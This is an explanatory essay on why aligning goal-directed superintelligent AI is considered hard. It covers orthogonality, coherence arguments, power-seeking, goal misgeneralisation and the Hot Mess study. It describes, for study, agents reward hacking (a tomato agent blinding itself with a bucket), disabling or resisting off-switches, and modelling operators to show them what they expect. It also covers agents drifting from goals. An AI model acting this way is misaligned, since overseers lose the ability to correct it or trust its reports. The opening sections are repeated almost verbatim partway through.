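# Why aligning a goal-directed superintelligent agent is considered hard: planning, self-improvement and resource acquisition

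## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose goals match what people want from them. Much of the concern about future systems rests on an argument about mistakes in those goals. While an AI is weak, a mistake costs little: the system does something useless, somebody notices, and the developers fix it. In an AI that can plan across many domains, improve itself and acquire resources, the same mistake could be catastrophic. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an early version of the reasoning in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to develop it. In outline it runs:

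1. The goal an AI ends up with will differ somewhat from the one its designers wanted. (Empirical.)
2. An AI that plans well will find extreme ways to satisfy that goal. (Partly conceptual, partly empirical.)
3. Most goals make resources and survival useful. (Mostly conceptual.)
4. Self-improvement raises the AI's capability and shortens the time people have to correct it. (Empirical.)
5. So an error that was once harmless and fixable becomes large and lasting. (The conclusion.)

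The labels matter because reflection alone can settle only a little of this. For step 2, a more thorough search finds options that score at least as well on the stated goal, more or less by definition. It doesn't follow that those options are bad for people; that depends on the goal and on the world. Step 3 has a similar gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, and Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank. (The same paper restates Joe Carlsmith's six-premise version of the argument, which adds the incentives to build such systems and the step from lost control to catastrophe.)

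Step 4 depends on how fast capability grows. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligent AI, cites the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to far beyond any human player in three days. This is decent evidence that an AI can pass through the human range quickly, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, because Go is a closed game with a clear winner and people designed AlphaGo Zero's training.

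### Agents, goals and superintelligence

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because it predicts they will lead to outcomes it ranks higher than others. Its goal is whatever determines that ranking. None of this requires consciousness. A chess program meets this definition within its game, but a simple thermostat doesn't because it makes no predictions. Planning means searching over sequences of actions by predicting their consequences. For example, a chess program considers a move, the likely replies and its own answers to those, then picks the line that looks most likely to win.

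Decision theorists usually write the ideal case as

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where $a$ is an action, $o$ a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ the probability of that outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ a number for how highly the agent ranks it. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the ideal agent takes the action with the highest one. What the agent knows about the world goes into $P$; what it is after goes into $U$. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether real minds come apart so neatly.

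A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps achieve another goal. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms every human at practically every cognitive task. Go programs don't count because they outperform humans at only one task. The argument may not depend on full superintelligence, though. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI superior to people in a few strategically important domains might be able to overpower them.

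### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Step 1 covers two failures. The designers may write down the wrong objective, or they may write down the right one and the system may learn something else.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small example of a misspecified goal, a stated objective that differs from what the designers want. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns reward. It moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by walking onto them. At every time step each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, so the job never ends. The reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered to the agent. If the agent steps into the grid cell that holds a bucket, it in effect puts the bucket over its head. It can then no longer see any dry tomatoes, so it collects the maximum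 reward while the plants dry out.

The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for how many tomatoes actually had water. They trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each. Both earned high reward but did badly on the hidden score. Neither had malfunctioned, since standing in the bucket was the best way to earn reward. Leike and colleagues add that an agent has a reason to fix its own clumsiness, because clumsiness reduces its reward, but no reason to fix a faulty reward function.

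Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a text version of the same grids. In the tomato grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, and two of the other three models also showed a gap. I would not rely heavily on the tomato numbers.

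## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose goals match what people want from them. Much of the concern about future systems rests on an argument about mistakes in those goals. While an AI is weak, a mistake costs little: the system does something useless, somebody notices, and the developers fix it. In an AI that can plan across many domains, improve itself and acquire resources, the same mistake could be catastrophic. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an early version of the reasoning in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to develop it. In outline it runs:

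1. The goal an AI ends up with will differ somewhat from the one its designers wanted. (Empirical.)
2. An AI that plans well will find extreme ways to satisfy that goal. (Partly conceptual, partly empirical.)
3. Most goals make resources and survival useful. (Mostly conceptual.)
4. Self-improvement raises the AI's capability and shortens the time people have to correct it. (Empirical.)
5. So an error that was once harmless and fixable becomes large and lasting. (The conclusion.)

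The labels matter because reflection alone can settle only a little of this. For step 2, a more thorough search finds options that score at least as well on the stated goal, more or less by definition. It doesn't follow that those options are bad for people; that depends on the goal and on the world. Step 3 has a similar gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, and Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank. (The same paper restates Joe Carlsmith's six-premise version of the argument, which adds the incentives to build such systems and the step from lost control to catastrophe.)

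Step 4 depends on how fast capability grows. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligent AI, cites the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to far beyond any human player in three days. This is decent evidence that an AI can pass through the human range quickly, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, because Go is a closed game with a clear winner and people designed AlphaGo Zero's training.

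### Agents, goals and superintelligence

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because it predicts they will lead to outcomes it ranks higher. Its goal is whatever determines that ranking. None of this requires consciousness. A chess program is a goal-directed agent within its game, but a simple thermostat is not, because it makes no predictions. Planning means searching over sequences of actions by predicting their consequences. For example, a chess program examines a move, the likely replies and its own answers to those, then picks the line that looks most likely to win.

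Decision theorists usually write the ideal case as

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where $a$ is an action, $o$ a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ the probability of that outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ a number for how highly the agent ranks it. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the ideal agent takes the action with the highest one. What the agent knows about the world goes into $P$; what it is after goes into $U$. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether real minds come apart so neatly.

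An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms every human at practically every cognitive task. Go programs beat every human at Go but have no knowledge of the rest of the world, so they don't count. Full superintelligence may not be necessary for the argument, though. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI superior to people in a few strategically important domains might already be able to overpower them.

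### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Step 1 covers two failures. Designers may write down the wrong objective, or they may write down the right one but get a system that has learned a different objective.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of a misspecified goal, meaning a stated objective that differs from what the designers want. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns reward. It moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by walking onto them. At every time step each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, so the job never ends. The reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered to the agent. One cell of the grid holds a bucket, and when the agent steps into that cell, it is as if the bucket were over its head. It can no longer see any dry tomatoes,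 so it collects the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for how many tomatoes really had water. Two learning algorithms, each trained for a million steps, earned high reward but did badly on the hidden score. Neither had malfunctioned, since standing in the bucket was the best way to earn reward under the reward function they were given. Leike and colleagues add that an agent has a reason to overcome its clumsiness, because clumsiness lowers its reward, but it has no reason to repair a faulty reward function.

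*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on a text version of the same grids. In the tomato grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, and two of the other three models also showed a gap. However, the prompts didn't state the purpose of the task, so a model could get a low hidden score simply because it hadn't been told the intended goal. In a boat-racing grid, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, out of roughly 45, so the missing instruction explained a good part of that model's failure, but not all of it.

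The second failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training situations but differs from the intended one elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opened chests earn reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing and the detours delayed the reward.

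The reward function was correct throughout, but the training mazes hardly distinguished "open chests" from "collect keys and open chests". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this explicit for its own version of the game. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent behaves much the same with either goal. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that also values collecting keys takes long detours to get them. An agent trained only on the first kind of level can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward while pursuing the wrong goal.

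Langosco and colleagues say an agent misgeneralises when it earns low reward in a new setting and its behaviour there is still better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by an unoptimised mechanism. The second condition excludes incompetence, such as when an agent loses its skills in the new setting and bumps into walls. An agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, and this possibility carries over to the larger argument.

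More varied training helps, sometimes a lot. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin normally sits at the far right, agents learned to run right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Moving the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this error. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins placed anywhere. Both fixes depended on somebody knowing to vary the coin's position.

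Thorstad grants that goals can go wrong to some degree but doubts that such errors grow to catastrophic size. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, given the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad is right that no key-collecting agent comes near a catastrophe, but GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dispute is about what would guide a model's choices, not what it says about a plan. The orthogonality thesis concerns whether understanding what people want brings any inclination to do it.

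### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In the formula above, one could improve $P$ without limit while leaving $U$ unchanged, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi.

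The five-step argument depends on something like this. If becoming more intelligent reliably improved an agent's goals, the error in step 1 would shrink as the AI became more dangerous, and the problem would solve itself. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, so designers have to build them in.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, in which each of those combinations is possible in some environment.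 Its counterexamples count only against the strong version. Even the weak version, if true, means that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

The main objection, made by Müller and Cannon (2021) in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, is that the case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. When people say a superintelligence would escape human control, they imagine general intelligence like ours, only more of it. Humans can reflect on their goals, find them silly or wrong, and change them, so a mind that surpasses us in every domain should be able to do that too. When people defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean only skill at reaching a given goal, which a Go program has without any information about the world beyond the board. On this view, no single kind of intelligence makes both claims true.

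Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies by asking what standard the AI would use when it reflects. Suppose an AI that wants to maximise paperclips considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. Because it still has its original goal, it judges both options by how many paperclips they would lead to, and so keeps that goal. The AI can think about its goal, but finds no reason to give it up by the standard it uses. In unusual cases it would switch. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and it would then change to save the paperclips.

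Dung draws a related distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and not care about their conclusions, as some people apparently do. Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. Even if they are correct, Dung argues, this gives little comfort, because internalism only limits what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine could still say "killing is wrong" and go on killing, and internalists would only deny that its judgement was sincere.

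This reply seems convincing for an agent with a single, fixed final goal, but people are not obviously like that, and a trained neural network may not be either. Dung also says the thesis would be undermined by showing that an agent must have particular final goals to acquire, or to possess, certain problem-solving abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues along those lines that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for organisms, but reinforcement learning is an awkward case for the argument, since developers can train a system to superhuman skill on a reward as arbitrary as a video-game score. Dung concedes that it is an open question whether they could produce *general* ability with any reward they chose.

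Even a complete defence of the orthogonality thesis would establish less than some writers want from it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people argue for a claim about what is possible and then rely on it as a claim about what is likely. The complaint is fair, because the thesis implies only that smarter systems are not guaranteed to be good. Any estimate of how often they will turn out bad has to come from evidence about how training shapes goals.

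### Which abilities bring which problems

Yudkowsky asked when each problem begins. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, lists abilities that make a different kind of safety work necessary once an AI has them. Some are absolute thresholds, such as knowing that it runs on a computer. Others are relative to people, such as thinking of strategies that no human would have considered. The entry gives no single definition of an "advanced" agent, because an AI could become powerful in several ways.

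The off-switch is its worked example. For an AI to resist shutdown on its own initiative, two things have to be in place:

- **Strategic awareness.** The AI knows that it is a computer program, that it has an off-switch, and that its goals are less likely to come about if someone uses it.
- **Choice by consequences across domains.** The AI works backwards from the outcome it ranks highest to actions that would produce it, wherever those actions lie.

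To resist shutdown, an agent must both choose actions by their expected results and have a model of the world that includes its off-switch. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but its plans can't involve its power cable because its model of the world contains only the board. A system that could describe its off-switch accurately, but didn't choose actions by their results, would have no reason to disable it. Suppose an agent that meets both conditions has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, no chance if someone switches it off, and a 50% chance of being switched off. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 45% to 90%, so the task gives it a reason to do so even if it has no fear of death.

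An agent below Yudkowsky's threshold can also learn to interfere with an off-switch if training happens to reward it. In another grid from Leike and colleagues, the agent's path to its goal crosses a tile that halts it half the time, and a button off to the side disables the halting. One of the two algorithms learned to press the button, although it did not know it was a computer. It had pressed the button by chance during training and collected more reward afterwards. Developers have a chance to notice this kind of interference because it appears during training. An agent above the threshold could work out how to resist for the first time in a situation its developers never tested.

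The entry treats other abilities in the same way:

| Ability | Problem it brings |
|---|---|
| Choosing actions by their consequences across many domains | Forbidding one harmful strategy leads the AI to the nearest one that nobody has forbidden |
| Knowing its own situation, including who can modify it | Reasons to avoid shutdown and changes to its goal |
| Modelling human minds | Manipulating people, or showing its operators what they expect to see |
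| Searching options that people cannot imagine | Nobody can list the dangerous plans in advance |
| Gaining capability quickly | Good behaviour in earlier tests stops being a guide, and several problems may arrive at once |

Arbital's remark that the machine-learning algorithms of its day were nowhere near resisting an off-switch predates current language models. The thresholds don't depend on that date, and an AI need not cross them all at once. It might model its operators well enough to mislead them long before it could design a better version of itself. One commenter objected that the entry shifts between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and urged control methods that work across the whole range.

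## Will a very capable AI pursue goals consistently?

The five-step argument assumes that the agent's goal stays fixed while it plans and acts. An AI whose goal changed every few hours could still do damage, but it wouldn't carry through a plan that takes months. There are three main reasons to expect consistency: agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources, hard tasks require aiming steadily at one outcome, and customers pay for AI that finishes work on its own.

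### The coherence argument

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in New York, it will pay to go to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York. At $100 a trip, it ends up where it began with $300 less, and its preferences will lead it to make the same trips again. Anyone who noticed this could repeatedly profit by selling it tickets.

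Omohundro inferred a general pressure from cases like this. Competitors and natural selection act only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. On his account, it would in the limit behave as if it maximised expected utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles like the traveller's. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that no outcome is so good or so bad that a low enough probability can't offset it.

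Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this theorem has nothing to do with losing resources. The coherence argument also needs the claim that any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility risks ending up worse off by its own standards, without gaining anything in exchange. Thornley examined the theorems people cite for this claim and found that none establishes it. The closest, the Complete Class Theorem, deals with self-defeating strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity.

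Completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, as you would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the matter, but it probably doesn't. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent that has one can't be an expected-utility maximiser, because expected utility gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared.

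Somebody could try to exploit such an agent by offering it the egg now or, if it passes that up, a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so it might pass up the egg. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it might then take the egg minus a dollar, which is a pure loss. It can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, which here means taking the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent against every trap of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

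Thornley therefore rejects the inference that an agent that avoids sure losses must maximise expected utility. An agent with circular preferences, like Omohundro's traveller, still suffers losses that the rule does not prevent. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and proves that version false.

Philosophers have also questioned whether a capable AI would remove every exploitable inconsistency in its preferences. A company board that votes by majority can have circular preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. For example, two of three directors might prefer X to Y, two might prefer Y to Z, and two might prefer Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because outsiders can rarely exploit it. An AI might do better to spend its effort detecting fraud and threats, which work even on agents with consistent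 preferences.

Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion would predict very little by itself. The traveller may like Memphis on Monday, Chicago on Tuesday and New York on Wednesday, and so have good reason to pay for the round trip. If outcomes can be this specific, any behaviour maximises some utility function. An agent can also care about its own actions, not just their results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …*, a forum post, starts from a trading agent that ranks states of the world only by profit, and argues that agents with preferences over their own actions could in theory be just as competitive.

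The coherence argument therefore gives some reason to expect capable AIs to lose the inconsistencies that most hinder their goals, but not much reason to expect them to be single-minded maximisers. However, the case for danger doesn't require single-minded maximisers. An agent with gaps in its preferences may be unable to rank eggs against albums and still consistently prefer more paperclips to fewer for ten years.

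### Hard tasks and paying customers

The task-demand argument starts from the work people want done. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) considers AI that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can write out the steps of such a project in advance, so developers can specify only the outcome, such as a treatment that removes the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. An AI given detailed steps could follow them without considering the outcome, as a cook can follow a recipe without thinking about the cake. Without those steps, it must judge each action by whether it leads to the outcome.

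Unforeseen obstacles do most of the work in the argument. An engineer designing a fusion rocket might test the steel, find it poor, and have to renegotiate or change suppliers. Training can't cover every setback of this sort, and preparing a response to each in advance would take a huge amount of computation. It is cheaper to keep hold of the outcome and work out a response when the setback arrives. If an AI has got past a hundred varied obstacles on the way to some goal, Barnett and Gillen expect it to get past another of roughly the same kind. They call such an AI approximately consequentialist, meaning that "it acts to bring about this outcome" describes its behaviour well, whatever is going on inside it. They write the condition for a purely outcome-based goal as

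$$I(a_{0..t};\ g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $a_{0..t}$ are the AI's early actions, $s_{t..t+k}$ are later states of the world, $g$ is whether the AI achieved its goal, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about one thing from another. An observer who already knows the later states learns almost nothing more about whether the AI succeeded by looking at its early actions. But checking whether the AI followed a rule such as "always act kindly" requires looking at the actions themselves. Real goals can combine desired outcomes with rules about actions, as in chess, where a player wants checkmate but must make legal moves.

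Barnett and Gillen don't claim that such an AI would be perfectly consistent or would use any means necessary. People often give up on plans, yet they have been goal-directed enough to reshape the planet. Barnett and Gillen also don't think the systems of early 2024 met the description, because GPT-4 behaved this way on familiar problems but often failed to on new ones.

This argument is stronger than the coherence argument, mainly because it requires weaker assumptions. But it doesn't show that an AI that keeps a goal for the length of a task will carry that goal into the next one. A system might work persistently on a cancer cure for three years and then, on request, switch to shipbuilding and work just as hard. Three years is long enough for a mistaken goal to do great harm, since a project of that size offers many chances to do something irreversible. But this kind of persistence isn't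 evidence that the AI has an aim of its own behind the tasks people give it.

Companies have a motive to build persistent agents. An agent that can finish a job unattended is worth more to customers, who save little labour if they must approve every step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Gillen worked, notes that the leading AI companies are explicitly trying to make their models goal-oriented, and describes solving problems over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing".

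This pressure has limits. Barnett and Gillen accept that much valuable work, such as writing fairly simple code, doesn't need these properties, and non-agentic designs might do some of the rest. Customers also want an agent to pursue *their* goal, and will stop paying for one that drifts from it or steadily pursues something else, provided they can tell. Market pressure is therefore a good reason to expect agents to pursue goals persistently, but a much weaker reason to expect those goals to be the right ones.

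### The Hot Mess study

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026) measured how models fail. The paper came from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic and follows up a 2023 essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He suggested that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess", meaning that they are harder to describe as pursuing any single goal.

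The researchers gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around their own average. The share of the total error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 to 1. As an illustration, suppose that an AI agent should order 100 parts for a factory, and that three different agents each do the job four times:

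| Agent | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 100, 110, 100, 110 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |

Agents A and B are equally bad on average. But A behaves as if somebody had told it to order 110 parts, and its surplus grows with every order. The researchers associate bias with the pursuit of a wrong goal because biased errors all go in the same direction. B's errors tend to cancel out, though any one of them could stop the production line. Failures dominated by variance would look more like industrial accidents. In a blog post on the study, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

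However, bias isn't proof of a goal, because a model that has learned a false fact will repeat the same wrong answer without pursuing one.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 family, which let the researchers compare sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench and were scored on which automated tests their code passed. Finally, they answered safety questions about topics such as being disconnected. On one safety question, chosen as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

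The clearest finding is that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. However, instructing a model to think for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every frontier model except Sonnet 4.

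Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Compared with smaller models, their remaining errors were more consistent on easy MMLU questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, because extra size reduced bias faster than variance. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

In a synthetic experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, feeding its output back in as input. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster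 than variance as networks grew. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

That result bears directly on the five-step argument, where the concern is the reverse order, in which an AI becomes very good at pursuing goals before it has the right one. But the result is weak evidence because the networks learned from examples of correct moves towards a single, clearly defined target.

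### Objections to the study

The longest published reply is *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM on the forum LessWrong. RobertM mainly objects that "incoherence" here means the fraction of the error due to variance, which is far from the word's ordinary meaning. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, and its successor has 0.01 and 0.09. Incoherence rises from 10% to 90%, but the total error falls a hundredfold, and most people would call the successor more dependable. RobertM also objects that the small networks in the synthetic experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, so their failure doesn't show that they tend to pursue something else.

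RobertM and the researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM notes that in the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell as models got larger on four of the five groups of questions. The researchers replied in the comments that the overall pattern depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors. They conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their statements about superintelligence went too far, and they have since revised the wording.

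The finding about length holds up better against this criticism, but its cause is unclear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Answers from long attempts would then vary more, whether a model or a person made them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

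Another commenter, gwern, pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could count as highly incoherent. This is a bigger problem when researchers score individual moves against a fixed answer than when they score results, because a player that always wins has no error to divide up.

Hägele and colleagues state the most important limitation themselves. They split bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it would come to dominate, because greater capability shrinks variance and the first gap but doesn't fix a faulty training objective. The tomato-watering agent described earlier, which stood in the bucket to collect reward, was trained on such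 an objective. The study therefore offers some reassurance about AIs that acquire goals nobody trained into them, but not about AIs that learn a badly chosen objective well. Hägele and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend more work on misspecified goals.

### Inconsistent answers and long tasks

An AI's errors can vary widely between attempts even if it pursues a consistent goal within each one. If ten copies of an AI each settled on a different wrong goal on the first day and pursued it for a month, almost all of the error across the copies would be variance, even though each copy was consistent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledged in the LessWrong discussion that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are consistent with each other. One commenter doubted that such a system would be stable, since an AI that picks its goal so loosely might well pick another the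 next day. That seems plausible for a system that often loses track of what it was doing, but less so for one that writes its plan down and rereads it.

Over a long task, much depends on whether the agent corrects itself. Suppose each step knocks it off course by a random amount with a variance of 1. With no correction, the variance after 1,000 steps is 1,000. If the agent instead removes a tenth of its current deviation at every step, the variance levels off at

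$$\frac{1}{1-0.9^2} \approx 5.3$$

however long the task goes on. Hägele and colleagues make the general point that variance tends to build up unless something corrects it. They found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its first attempt and average over 32 of them. It can, however, notice that it has gone off course and steer back, which is the ability that Barnett and Gillen think hard tasks require. Steering back brings an agent closer to whatever it is aiming at, so the same ability would make an agent with a mistaken goal more consistent too.

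Capability can also make up for inconsistency. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, an AI that is a hundred times as capable as a person but wastes 90% of its effort would still be ten times as effective as a person who wastes none.

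The study's frontier models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. More recent research directly studies "goal drift", an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested language-model agents that were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, then pressured to do something else. Earlier work had found that such pressure could make agents drift, but recent agents mostly held to their goal. However, when these agents started with a record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

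This result fits the task-demand and commercial arguments, since developers have been training for persistence and seem to be getting it. Keeping to a trading goal is much milder than resisting shutdown, which researchers test separately. The result also suggests that these agents take their goal partly from the text they are given, including text that another system wrote. Such an agent can be persistent and still end up with a goal that nobody chose.

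Drift often follows a pattern that *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task. An agent answering a question that needs several pieces of evidence may keep searching for one it has already found. In a team of agents, the one checking results may reject work that already meets the goal. These failures mostly waste time, but in each of them the agent consistently pursues an instrumental goal as if it were the final one.

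Some drift may happen because the model loses track of its goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), on agents that act over hundreds or thousands of steps, separates cases where the goal no longer appears in the later text from cases where it still appears but the model has stopped connecting it to the thing it is about. Developers have good reason to fix both problems, but doing so has a drawback. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that difficulty sticking to a goal over long contexts is one thing that currently limits the danger from deceptive or manipulative agents.

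## Why does better planning make a mistaken goal more harmful?

A persistent agent with a slightly mistaken goal can still be useful if it doesn't pursue that goal too hard. Designers usually give an AI a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Many proxies are decent guides to the options people normally consider, but become unreliable when the AI searches well beyond those options.

Suppose an AI runs a delivery service and divides a budget of 10 units between speed and quality. The owner's true value is

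$$V = \sqrt{\text{speed}} + \sqrt{\text{quality}}$$

so each extra unit of either is worth a little less than the one before. The owner can measure only speed, and makes that the proxy. The service starts with 2 units in each, which leaves 6 unspent.

| Speed (the proxy) | Quality | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the AI pays for speed with unspent money, so the proxy and the true value rise together. Once the budget runs out, it can only add speed by taking money from quality. Moving one more unit then adds 0.17 to the true value through speed but subtracts 0.41 through lost quality. An AI too weak to get past a speed of 8 would look well aligned, and the owner could not tell from its record what a stronger one would do.

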